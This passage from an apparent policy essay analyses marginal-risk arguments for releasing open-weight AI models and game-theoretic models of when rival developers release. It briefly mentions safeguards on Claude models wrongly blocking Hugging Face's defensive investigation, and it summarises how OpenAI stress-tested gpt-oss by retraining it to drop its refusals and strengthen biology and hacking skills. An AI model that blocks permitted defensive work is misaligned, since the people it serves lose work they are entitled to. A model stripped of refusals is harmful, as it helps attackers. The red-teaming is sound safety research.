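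The first verdict rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks without human guidance. Even Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which defends open weights, concedes that an open model at this level is a harder case than earlier ones, because the weakness of real computer systems is much more tangible than the hypothetical dangers people saw in GPT-4. A finding of low marginal risk should therefore state when it was made and what level of capability it covers.

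The most detailed published test of this kind concerns gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked two questions before the release. The first, about the absolute level of danger, was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

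*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the larger gpt-oss model. The researchers took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less able. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

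For comparison they used three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's own closed model o3. On the company's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss did as follows:

| Test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | About level with Kimi K2 |
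| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in unpublished procedures | Clearly better than the rivals |

It beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge and scored lower than o3 on the other three tests. On four more tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. The hacking version never reached o3's level. In five simulated networks, every model failed completely without hints.

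OpenAI had not retrained the rival models, so the comparison probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of what an attacker could already get. Wallace and colleagues also compared the ordinary release version with its rivals. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly so. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

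Some of the reported results had margins of error several points wide, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model on the tacit knowledge test. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored about the same, and the best models were within five points of human experts. Such a test can show that models are roughly alike, but it would miss a small increase in danger.

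In 2026 the US start-up Thinking Machines justified the release of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small on similar grounds. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that would not refuse harmful requests. None of this revealed abilities in weapons or hacking beyond those of existing open models. The company called this finding "important but not sufficient" and also asked whether its models would make an existing harmful ability meaningfully easier to use.

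In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. So a developer that says its model adds nothing new has often not done the tests that would show this.

### Restraint may slow the rival

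The hazard rate in the formula is the rate at which rivals would release if the developer held back. An estimate based on past gaps between models is probably too high, because in most of those cases rivals could learn from the leader's release.

Suppose holding back halves the rate, from 0.2 to 0.1. Publishing now then adds 7 months of harm instead of 4.5, so a developer that used the old rate would underestimate the harm by more than a third. A halving is plausible. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind American ones if they could not follow them closely. One developer's restraint can also lead another to wait, as when Hugging Face delayed publishing a larger model because OpenAI was waiting.

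EleutherAI would reply that withholding a model could no longer slow other groups down. OpenAI had already published the recipe, and other groups needed money and chips, which they could get without anyone's weights. Withholding a model could even speed rivals up, because a company that wants the users and attention that come with having the best open model has a reason to hurry if nobody else has released one. If that raised the rate to 0.3, the added harm would fall to 3.2 months.

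How much withholding a model slows a rival depends on what the rival lacks. A rival that is short of ideas or good training data learns a lot from a release, so withholding should slow it. One that already knows the method and is waiting for a new data centre will probably finish at about the same time either way. A developer that already offers the model as a hosted service has given away part of its advantage, because rivals can train on the model's answers. If the model is built on an idea that nobody outside the developer has seen, it seems better to assume that rivals will catch up more slowly without a release.

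### When every developer counts only its own addition

Suppose five developers have equivalent models, and each expects the other four to publish at a rate of 0.2 per month apiece, regardless of what it does. Each developer therefore expects a combined rate of 0.8 per month and estimates that publishing now would add 1.25 months of harm. All five decide that this is acceptable and publish. Their estimates add up to only 6.25 months, but the actual harm lasts 12 months, and there would have been none if all five had held back for the year.

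*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives an analogy from law. A worker was exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine, but some courts still hold all five operators liable.

A discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how little risk the last developer can appear to add. The post's author had assumed that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be between a third and a tenth of the total. A commenter replied with a deliberately bleak example in which each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 percent chance of doing so. With one developer, the risk of catastrophe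 is 72 percent. A second raises it to 86.4 percent and a third to 89.3 percent. The third adds less than 3 points, and since the developers are identical, each can regard itself as the third. The author accepted the correction but kept the main objection, that the group ends up taking a risk none of its members would defend.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems as background risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. By late 2025, several companies had written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies. When developers disagree about how dangerous a release would be, the most optimistic one can go ahead and so decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

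Defenders can answer that a developer controls only its own release. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced an open model for research, gives as one reason for its permissive licence that comparable models with very permissive licences had been coming out for a year, so a stricter licence would not have removed the overall risk in the field. In the five-developer example, a developer that holds back alone gives up all the benefits of publishing and prevents 1.25 months of harm.

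This reply seems right about what a single release changes when the others' plans are fixed, but it does not show that they are fixed. Some of the other four developers may be making the same calculation about the first, in which case one developer's credible promise to wait could change several decisions at once. A developer should at least compute both the harm its own release adds and the harm if every developer reasons as it does. If the first figure is 1.25 months and the second is 12, it has more to gain from an agreement with its rivals than from testing its own model better.

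### A baseline that keeps rising

Every release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. If developers approve any model that raises the monthly harm by no more than 5 percent over the most dangerous one already available, 15 releases could double the harm without any single step looking alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point in general terms. Wallace and colleagues make it about their own work, cautioning that a series of open releases could bring the field to High capability without any one of them being a clear jump, and that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well.

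Measurement error makes this worse. If a test has a margin of error of four points, a model that is three points more dangerous than its predecessor may pass as equivalent, and so may the one after it. The retrained gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests, and gains of about that size could build up undetected over successive releases.

Baselines have moved quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI's marginal test compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2. By July 2026, Moonshot had Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China reports that within a day K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. A developer that repeated OpenAI's test against K3 could publish a far more capable model than gpt-oss and still find that it added little risk. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised the gpt-oss decision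 for resting on a "moving target", with no outside body to oversee it. It also noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests.

The choice of baseline can hide growth in total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that companies are inconsistent about which they mean. When each release is compared only with the latest models, every one can look safe even as their combined risk becomes unacceptable. Comparing releases with the 2023 baseline makes that growing total visible.

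The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai helped to write, has some of the same difficulty. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. But the models that count as well below the frontier become more dangerous every year. The framework partly makes up for this by setting fixed red lines that no release may cross, and by recommending that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

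A fixed limit of this kind is the best reply available to defenders of the marginal test. OpenAI did not rely on that test alone. It also required that gpt-oss stay below its High threshold after hostile retraining, regardless of what rivals had published. EleutherAI's exception for an unprecedentedly large model worked in a similar way. Defenders can add that the baseline has risen, and that once Kimi K3 is out, withholding a weaker model does not return the baseline to its 2023 level.

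They also argue that defences improve along with the models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore include new defences among their six steps. Open models trail closed ones by some months, so defenders who can use the closed models have that time to prepare. Whether that is enough depends on how fast organisations repair their systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A fixed limit also gives no guidance once a rival has crossed it. The developer must then either keep to a limit that no longer protects anyone or abandon it when the danger is greatest.

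### A second model may be easier to misuse

The simple case assumed that a second equivalent model adds no harm. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to be true of deliberate misuse: bad actors must know about the existing dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from having both models instead of one. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can each do the part of a job that the other does badly. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, the number of people using unsafe models also matters, so a second popular model adds harm even if it is no more capable than the first.

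Models with similar scores probably differ most in how much they cost to run. Few individuals have the hardware to run Kimi K3. A model with the same benchmark scores that ran on a single chip would reach far more people. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to have a 75 percent chance of solving a professional-level hacking puzzle. If each attempt is cheap, someone searching published code for flaws on their own machines can afford that many.

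The formula can allow for a difference in ease of use. Suppose the new model is easier to use than the rival's and so causes 1.5 units of harm a month instead of 1. Publishing it now leads to 18 units over the year. Holding it back leads to about 7.5, from the rival's later release, so publishing adds 10.5 units instead of 4.5. If the rival's model is already out, publishing the new one still adds 6.

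Supporters of open release reply that ease of use also helps the people protecting systems. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in an open letter that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

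Another reply is that even the hardest models to run may become easier to use. If someone has already published a version of the rival's model that is cheap to run and has its safeguards removed, a new model that needs less hardware than the rival's original adds less risk than that difference suggests. A developer can check this before release by comparing the cost of completing a harmful task with its own model to the cost with the best downloadable version of the rival's.

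## Choosing the date: release first, wait, or follow

After estimating when a rival will release and how much harm its own release would add, a developer still has to pick a date. Each extra month improves the model and allows more testing, but another developer may release first. Economists call this a preemption game, in which each player chooses when to act and whoever acts first gains at the others' expense.

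### How a preemption game works

The standard model comes from Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Two identical firms can each adopt a new technology once, and the cost of adopting falls over time. A firm earns more while it is the only adopter than after the other follows. Each firm sees immediately when the other adopts, and neither can commit to a date in advance.

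The solution starts with the second firm's decision and works backwards. Once one firm has adopted, the other no longer has a reason to race, so it waits until the cost has fallen far enough to suit it. Each firm can therefore compare what it would earn by leading at any earlier date with what it would earn by following. At the very beginning, the cost is so high that following earns more, but later leading earns more.

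Each firm would most like to lead at the date when leading is most profitable. But if one firm plans to adopt then, the other can do better by adopting a day earlier, and the first can respond by moving a day earlier still. This continues until adoption is so early, and so expensive, that leading is no more profitable than following. One firm adopts at that date and the other waits. According to Hoppe's (2002) survey of the field, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, each firm is equally likely to be the leader.

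In this equilibrium, the two firms adopt at different dates. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) describes both firms adopting at the preemption date as the worst outcome, since each pays the high early cost and neither has the market to itself. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms wait and adopt late instead of racing.

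### A model of AI release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, adapts this game to AI developers and uses it to compare regulations and examine when a lagging developer would publish its weights. In this version, developers have a reason to wait because their models improve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first developer to release gets a share α of the market and the second gets the rest. If they release simultaneously, each gets half. A developer's payoff is the quality of its model at release multiplied by its market share, discounted for the time until release.

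In Qi's example, quality after development time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*), the discount rate is 0.1 and α is 0.7. A developer with no rival should release when the proportional growth rate of quality has fallen to the discount rate. That happens at *t* = 2.40, when quality is 91 percent of its maximum.

Suppose the developer knows that a rival will release at date *s*. The developer can release just before the rival and take 70 percent of the market, or release after the rival and take 30 percent. If the rival releases before 2.40 and the developer follows, the developer no longer has to hurry, so it should release at 2.40, which earns 0.21.

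| Rival's date *s* | Payoff from releasing first | Payoff from following at 2.40 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | Follow |
| 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Either |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.21 | Release just before the rival |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.21 | Release just before the rival |
| After 2.40 | 0.50, by releasing at 2.40 | Less than 0.21 | Release at 2.40 |

The lower threshold, 0.38, depends heavily on the first-mover advantage. If the first developer gets only 55 percent of the market, the threshold rises to about 1.05, so the developer should let a rival go first unless the rival would release later than that. If the first developer gets 90 percent, the threshold falls to 0.08. A developer should therefore worry far less about coming second if its customers can switch models in an afternoon than if they build their software around a single supplier.

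The threshold also falls as the number of rivals grows. Qi assumes that the first developer keeps 70 percent of the market however many rivals it has, and that the rivals split the other 30 percent. The threshold is 0.17 with three developers and 0.08 with five. This assumption probably exaggerates the pressure, because the first of five developers would probably keep less of the market than the first of two.

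A developer whose model improves faster than its rival's can wait longer. If the rival's model improves half as fast, then by the same calculation the rival would rather follow than lead until about 0.62, so the developer can wait until then with little fear that the rival will release first. If the rival's model improves a quarter as fast, the date is 0.91. Even with a large lead in speed, the developer can safely wait for only part of the time it would choose if it had no rival.

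Qi concludes the opposite, that a faster developer releases earlier. The formula behind this result sets the faster developer's payoff from leading equal to the slower developer's payoff from following. Neither developer chooses between those two payoffs, so the result seems to be a mistake.

### When the rival's date is uncertain

Developers rarely know *s*. At best they can estimate a hazard rate for the rival's release. It is then worth continuing to work as long as the gain from another day exceeds the daily hazard rate multiplied by what the developer would lose if the rival released first. Steg uses the same condition to find how high the rival's hazard rate must be for a firm to be willing to act now.

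Suppose being beaten would cost a developer $100 million and the hazard rate is 0.2 a month. Another month of work is worth doing if it adds more than about $20 million to the value of the release. That gain can include any harm the work would prevent, to the extent the developer counts it.

The next table applies the rule to Qi's example. It shows when a developer should plan to release, assuming the developer will follow at 2.4 if the rival releases first.

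| Rival's hazard rate per unit of time | Planned date if the first gets 70% | Planned date if the first gets 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Qi does not say how long a unit of time is. If it is a year, a hazard rate of 0.2 a month is 2.4 a year, and a developer facing a 70 percent first-mover share should plan to release after less than nine months instead of 29. The exact figures mean little, since nobody has measured how fast a real model's value grows with development. But the table suggests that moderate uncertainty about a rival is enough to justify a much earlier release, and that the size of the first-mover advantage matters about as much as the hazard rate.

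### Why two developers would not release together

In Qi's model, if both developers release at 0.38, they split the market and earn 0.15 each, but either could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. The model therefore doesn't support Qi's conclusion that both release at 0.38, or the prediction that real releases will come in clusters. Qi finds the 0.38 figure by comparing the leader's payoff with that of a follower who releases at 2.40, so the figure itself depends on one developer waiting.

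According to an appendix to the paper, the developers randomise to deal with the chance of a tie. But in the randomised equilibrium that Steg analyses, the chance of a tie at the preemption date is zero, and one firm leads while the other waits. The model therefore predicts two widely separated releases, at 0.38 and 2.40, rather than a cluster.

The mistake also makes the race look worse than it is. Qi measures the benefit to society by adding up the discounted value of half of each model's value minus the harm it does. The total is 0.70 if both developers wait until 2.40, −0.59 if both release at 0.38, and about 0.06 if one leads and the other follows. On this measure the race still does a lot of damage, but only half as much as the paper reports.

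With some changes, the model can produce clusters of releases. Suppose neither developer can release before date 1 because neither has finished training. A developer that expects its rival to release at date 1 earns 0.29 by releasing at the same time and only 0.21 by following, so both release as soon as they can. The same result holds if the earliest possible release date is any date later than about 0.61.

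A more realistic first-mover advantage has a similar effect. In Qi's model, a developer gets the full 70 percent by releasing a moment before its rival, which is hard to believe when customers can compare both models the next day. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, consider a market in which the first firm's eventual share grows with the length of its lead. Under their formula, the first firm gets half the market with no lead, 61 percent with a lead of half a unit of time, and 70 percent with a lead of a full unit. If this replaces the fixed 70 percent in Qi's example, both developers release together at about 0.98 and each earns 0.28. They wait longer because releasing a day earlier gains them almost nothing.

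*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that preemption alone can also produce clusters if there are at least three firms. If being third is much worse than being second, firms compete hard to be second, and the second firm moves early. A firm that wants to be first must then move even earlier, at a higher cost, and has the market to itself only briefly. If having the market to itself is not much better than sharing it with one other firm, no firm moves first alone, and the first two move together.

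In one example, a single firm earns 440 per period, two earn 300 each and three earn 150 each. The first two firms invest together at about time 11.0, and the third invests at 15.9. If two firms earn only 240 each, the three invest separately, at about 10.5, 12.4 and 15.9. Several companies now build leading AI models, so a three-firm model is closer to the real market than a two-firm model. But this model assumes a falling cost and a product that never changes, and its last firm never invests at the same time as another.

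### Whether more development means less harm

Qi assumes that harm always falls as a model gets better, and that a perfect model does none. This fits harms such as bad medical advice, which more work should reduce, but not deliberate misuse. A better model is also better at finding flaws in software, so extra months of training also help someone who uses it to break into a hospital's network.

Suppose instead that the harm is the model's ability multiplied by the share of misuse that gets past its safeguards. Let ability be 1 − e^(−*t*), as before, and let the share that gets through fall more slowly, as e^(−*t*/2). The harm is then 0.26 for a release at 0.38, rises to 0.38 for one at about 1.1, and falls to 0.27 for one at 2.40. A developer that delayed from 0.38 to 1.1 would release a more dangerous model. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a delay can increase the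 harm if the developer uses it mainly to improve the model's ability.

A developer should therefore distinguish time spent training a more capable model from time spent testing and safeguarding a finished one. Qi's model uses one time variable for both, but a company can stop training and work only on safeguards. The harm should then fall with time, even if it would otherwise have risen.

The effect of a delay also depends on what other people do during it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that decides when defenders and attackers get a new language model. The harm to defenders depends only on the gap between their abilities and the attackers'. Giving both sides the model at once favours attackers, because defenders have to build and test a repair for a flaw, while attackers only have to exploit it. Releasing to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, narrows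 or reverses the gap.

*The Oracle's Gambit* found that giving defenders early access was the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the cases it simulated. The inputs were estimates from language models, surveyed like a panel of experts, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular release. The general point still seems right, because defenders can use even a short delay to make repairs that may protect people for good, while a longer delay without repairs protects them only until it ends.

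### When the rival's model is larger

In Qi's model, the first developer keeps its 70 percent share forever. It may soon lose that share if the rival's model is larger and clearly better. Suppose a rival will release such a model at date 1, cutting the developer's share to 30 percent from then on. Releasing just before the rival now earns 0.17 instead of 0.40, less than the 0.21 from waiting until 2.40. Releasing at 0.5 to have some time alone earns only 0.12, because the developer's model is worse that early and half a unit of time is short compared with the many years of profits counted in the example.

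This result changes if models go out of date quickly. A discount rate of 0.1 gives substantial weight to profits years ahead, but a language model may be worth little a year after its release. At a discount rate of 1, releasing at 0.5 earns 0.11 and following earns 0.07, so even a short lead is worth having. A developer that expects a larger rival should therefore estimate how much of its model's lifetime revenue would come before the rival arrives.

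The effect on the wider race also depends on whether a developer that is behind can jump ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can preempt its rivals. Competition may stay vigorous where a trailing firm can leapfrog the leader. AI looks more like the second case, because a laboratory with a new data centre can train a larger model than the leader's, and customers have switched developers several times.

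A late entrant can even earn more than the first. In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) study two firms whose product improves for as long as they hold it back. In some cases the firms race, as in the standard model. In others, one enters early with a low-quality product and has the market to itself for a while, and the other enters later with a better product and earns more in total. In their worked example, this staggered entry occurs when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, because the two firms then serve different customers and compete less on price. Something similar may be happening in AI, where some customers want the most capable model and others want a cheap one that is good enough.

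### The case for going second

Evidence from other industries somewhat favors late entrants. Hoppe reports a study by Golder and Tellis of 50 markets in which late movers were more successful on average and almost half of the pioneers did not survive. Earlier studies had found an advantage for pioneers, partly because those studies left out pioneers that failed. Research on prescription drugs likewise found that a later entrant with a better product could overtake the first. But a study of 112 new industrial products in France found that followers did better the sooner they entered.

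There is also some evidence of preemption. When American newspapers were adopting a new kind of printing press in the 1960s, a paper whose only local rival had closed was less likely to adopt it. But most of the products in these studies lasted far longer than a language model does, so the results may not apply to AI.

Developers that follow learn from the first release how people misuse a new ability, which safeguards they get around, whether customers want it and how governments react. For example, a company that released a model like GPT-3 a year after OpenAI could have read about the medical spam that OpenAI had not foreseen.

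To add this to the example, suppose a release succeeds with probability *p*, the leader loses 0.3 if it fails, and the follower releases only if the leader succeeded. With a rival due at date 1, releasing first earns 0.40*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) on average and following earns 0.21*p*. Releasing first is better only if *p* is above about 62 percent. A developer that is quite unsure how its release will go may therefore prefer to wait and see how its rival's goes.

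Hoppe describes a model in which this uncertainty helps both firms. When the chance of success falls below a certain level, the race turns into a waiting game, and both firms' payoffs jump because neither rushes. Each may wait for the other, so a useful product may come late, but this matters less when the main worry is that dangerous models come out too soon.

Followers can also copy the leader. If copying makes a follower improve twice as fast once the leader has released, the follower's payoff in Qi's example rises only from 0.21 to 0.24, and the lower threshold moves from 0.38 to 0.44. The effect is small because the follower still gets 30 percent of the market. If copying also won back enough customers to raise that share to 45 percent, the threshold would move past 1.05. Copying therefore helps a follower more when customers are willing to switch back.

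### Rivals whose progress is hidden

In the models so far, each developer knows how good the other's model is. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, drop this assumption. Their main application is patents, where the first firm to file gets the advantage. Each firm's invention improves in random jumps that its rival cannot see. All a firm knows about its rival is that the rival has not filed yet.

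In the equilibrium that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe, each firm files for a patent once its invention reaches a minimum value. That minimum falls over time because the longer the race has lasted, the more likely it is that the rival has made progress and is close to filing.

For example, suppose a rival makes an important advance every three months on average. Ignoring the fact that it hasn't released anything yet, the chance that it has made at least two is 26 percent after three months, 59 percent after six and 91 percent after a year. If it had made very many, it would probably have released something by now, so the true chances are somewhat lower, but they still rise over time.

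This is consistent with the earlier point that silence is evidence against a rival having a finished model. Silence makes it less likely that the rival had already finished when the developer began watching, but it is weaker evidence of what the rival has achieved since. Over many months, the growing chance that the rival has finished in the meantime can outweigh the evidence from its silence. A developer that takes a quiet year as proof that its rivals are stuck is probably making a mistake.

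Firms in this model wait longer on average when progress is secret than when everyone can see it. When progress is public, each firm can tell when the other is about to act and moves just before it. The other expects this and moves earlier still, so both end up acting early. When progress is secret, a firm is less sure when it needs to move. Hopenhayn and Squintani add that leaks should make firms more afraid of preemption and more willing to file patents on minor inventions. A credible leak about an AI developer's unreleased model may therefore lead a rival to release sooner.

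These results cover how long firms wait but not how carefully they work in the meantime. Secrecy also has a drawback. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow down but see each other's new capabilities only after a lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Secrecy may therefore delay releases by racing companies but also make it harder for them to agree to stop.

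### Claude and ChatGPT in 2022

Anthropic finished training a chatbot called Claude in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, it was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and he knew releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but he decided against it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

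NDTV reported that Amodei, discussing the decision on a podcast in February 2026, said he had worried that releasing a powerful model too early would push other companies to launch their own without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the choice "very commercially expensive".

If Anthropic had cared only about profit, known ChatGPT's release date and expected a large first-mover advantage, its best choice under the preemption model would have been to release shortly before ChatGPT. The advantage does seem to have been large at first, since ChatGPT became the best-known product of its kind and stayed so for years. But it was not decisive, because by 2026 Musk was using Claude as a benchmark for his own models.

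Amodei's reasoning also differs from the standard model on the more basic question of how rivals respond to a release. In the model, a rival slows down after a release because it has already lost the race. Amodei expected a release to make rivals hurry. His view fits AI better, for at least two reasons. Developers race again with every new model, so one that has lost a round has reason to start the next one sooner. And before ChatGPT, nobody knew how many people wanted to talk to a chatbot. Its success showed every other company that the market was real, without their having to test it themselves.

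Anthropic probably delayed the race by a few months at most by withholding Claude from the public in 2022, since OpenAI started it anyway. It may not have delayed the race at all if people at OpenAI heard about Claude that year. In that case, keeping the model from the public would have done little to reassure them, and might have encouraged them to release first.

Amodei was describing his own company's motives more than three years later, and other explanations are possible. A start-up of 50 people may not have been ready to serve millions of users. But Anthropic gave a related reason at the time. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published in the month of Claude's release, said the company had begun deploying the model now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong post that quotes this line, takes it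 to mean that Claude was probably still a little ahead, though its author was unsure. Either way, Anthropic was deliberately following, waiting until a rival's release had reduced how much its own would advance the public state of the art.

### DeepSeek R1 and the releases of 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on important tests at a fraction of the cost. Qi writes that rival laboratories hurried to respond and that the whole market sped up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the company would bring some releases forward, and OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31.

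OpenAI seems to have hurried because of a rival, but the standard preemption model does not explain this well, because R1 was already out and OpenAI could no longer preempt it. A better explanation is that R1 changed OpenAI's estimate of how close its competitors were. In the table above, a developer that raises its estimate of the hazard rate from 0.5 to 1 should bring its planned release forward from 1.3 to 1.0. R1 was also free to download, which put pressure on OpenAI's prices whatever the state of the race.

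It is also unclear how much OpenAI's dates moved. The company had said in December 2024 that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January, and it did. Altman also had a reason to promise new models, because investors and customers were wondering whether OpenAI had lost its lead. A statement that releases will come sooner is weak evidence that they did, unless the earlier schedule is known.

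The releases of November 2025 are Qi's main evidence for clustering. xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, Google Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24. Qi says these three and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came out within six days, but the earliest date given for GPT-5.1 is November 12, so the four releases spanned up to 12 days.

Chance alone could produce such a cluster, but not often. Suppose four developers each release one major model every three months, on random days. All four would release within 12 days of each other in about 1 percent of quarters, so the chance of seeing this at least once in three years is roughly one in ten. A common cause therefore seems more likely than luck. Several firms may have been trying to preempt one another. They may also have wanted to launch before the December holidays, or in time for business customers' budgets for the next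 year. Developers that buy similar chips at about the same time may also finish training at about the same time. They would then release together, as in the version of the example where neither developer can release before a certain date.

Qi's earlier cases of clustering (GPT-4 in March 2023, Gemini in December 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024) are less persuasive. They span a year, which looks more like one company leading and others following. Qi also argues that competition shortens the time between releases, citing the 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But all three are OpenAI models, and the gaps depend partly on which versions the company chose to give a new number.

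In December 2025, after Gemini 3 had overtaken ChatGPT on major benchmarks, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI. According to Qi, Altman moved resources from other planned products to speed up the company's response, and managers overruled employees who asked for more time before release. The paper attributes the claim about managers only to unnamed industry sources. If true, it is the most direct evidence here that a rival's release can shorten testing.

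The code red came after Google's release, so OpenAI too was reacting after falling behind. In Qi's model, a company in that position waits until time 2.40, but OpenAI hurried and released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Laboratories cannot train a leading model from scratch in a week or two, so most of the work on GPT-5.2 must have come before the code red, which could have changed only the last steps and the release date. Those last steps include safety testing, where losing a few weeks would do the most harm.

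Outsiders cannot tell from release dates alone whether developers were racing or meeting a shared deadline, because either can produce a cluster of releases. A company's own records would help more. If the company moved its release to an earlier date after hearing about a rival's launch, without finishing the tests it had planned, competition probably caused the change.

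## Choosing how openly to release

A developer releasing a model must also decide whether to publish the weights or keep them on its own servers. Publishing gives away something the developer could have sold, so a leading developer loses more by publishing than one that is behind. A developer that is behind may even gain, because a free model lowers the price the leader can charge.

### Open weights as a competitive strategy

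Qi extends the release-timing model to include the choice between open and closed release. A closed release earns the usual share of the market. An open release earns nothing directly, but it makes switching between models easier, which reduces the first-mover advantage in every later release. A slower developer should publish its weights if its other businesses would gain more from that change than it would earn by following the leader with a closed model.

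Qi gives no figures for this extension, but we can use those from the earlier example. Suppose one developer's model improves half as fast as its rival's. If the first to release takes 70 percent of the market, the slower developer earns 0.17 by following with a closed model. If the first takes 90 percent, the slower developer earns only 0.06, so even a modest gain elsewhere would justify publishing. The faster developer earns about 0.30 at a 70 percent share, even if it releases early enough to be safe from preemption, so it would need to gain that much elsewhere to justify publishing.

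Nvidia is an extreme case of a company that profits from open models by selling something else, because it sells more chips when more people run AI models, whoever made them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter in July 2026 urging the US government not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Qi also argues that the prospect of a free rival pushes the leader to release sooner, which seems right up to a point. Suppose the leader would release at date 2.40 without competition, but a slower rival will publish a free model at date 3 that halves the leader's earnings from then on. If the leader's earnings arrive steadily, its best release date moves up from 2.40 to about 1.9, because more of its sales have to come before date 3.

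Once the free model is out, the effect should reverse. If the model cuts the first-mover share from 70 to 55 percent in the next round, developers would rather follow than lead until about 1.05, instead of 0.38, so they have less reason to race. Qi counts only the rush before the release, and cites the faster pace of releases after Meta's Llama as support. But ChatGPT had come out about three months before Llama, and it gave every company a reason to hurry. Qi leaves open whether publishing helps or harms society overall.

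### Meta's changes of course

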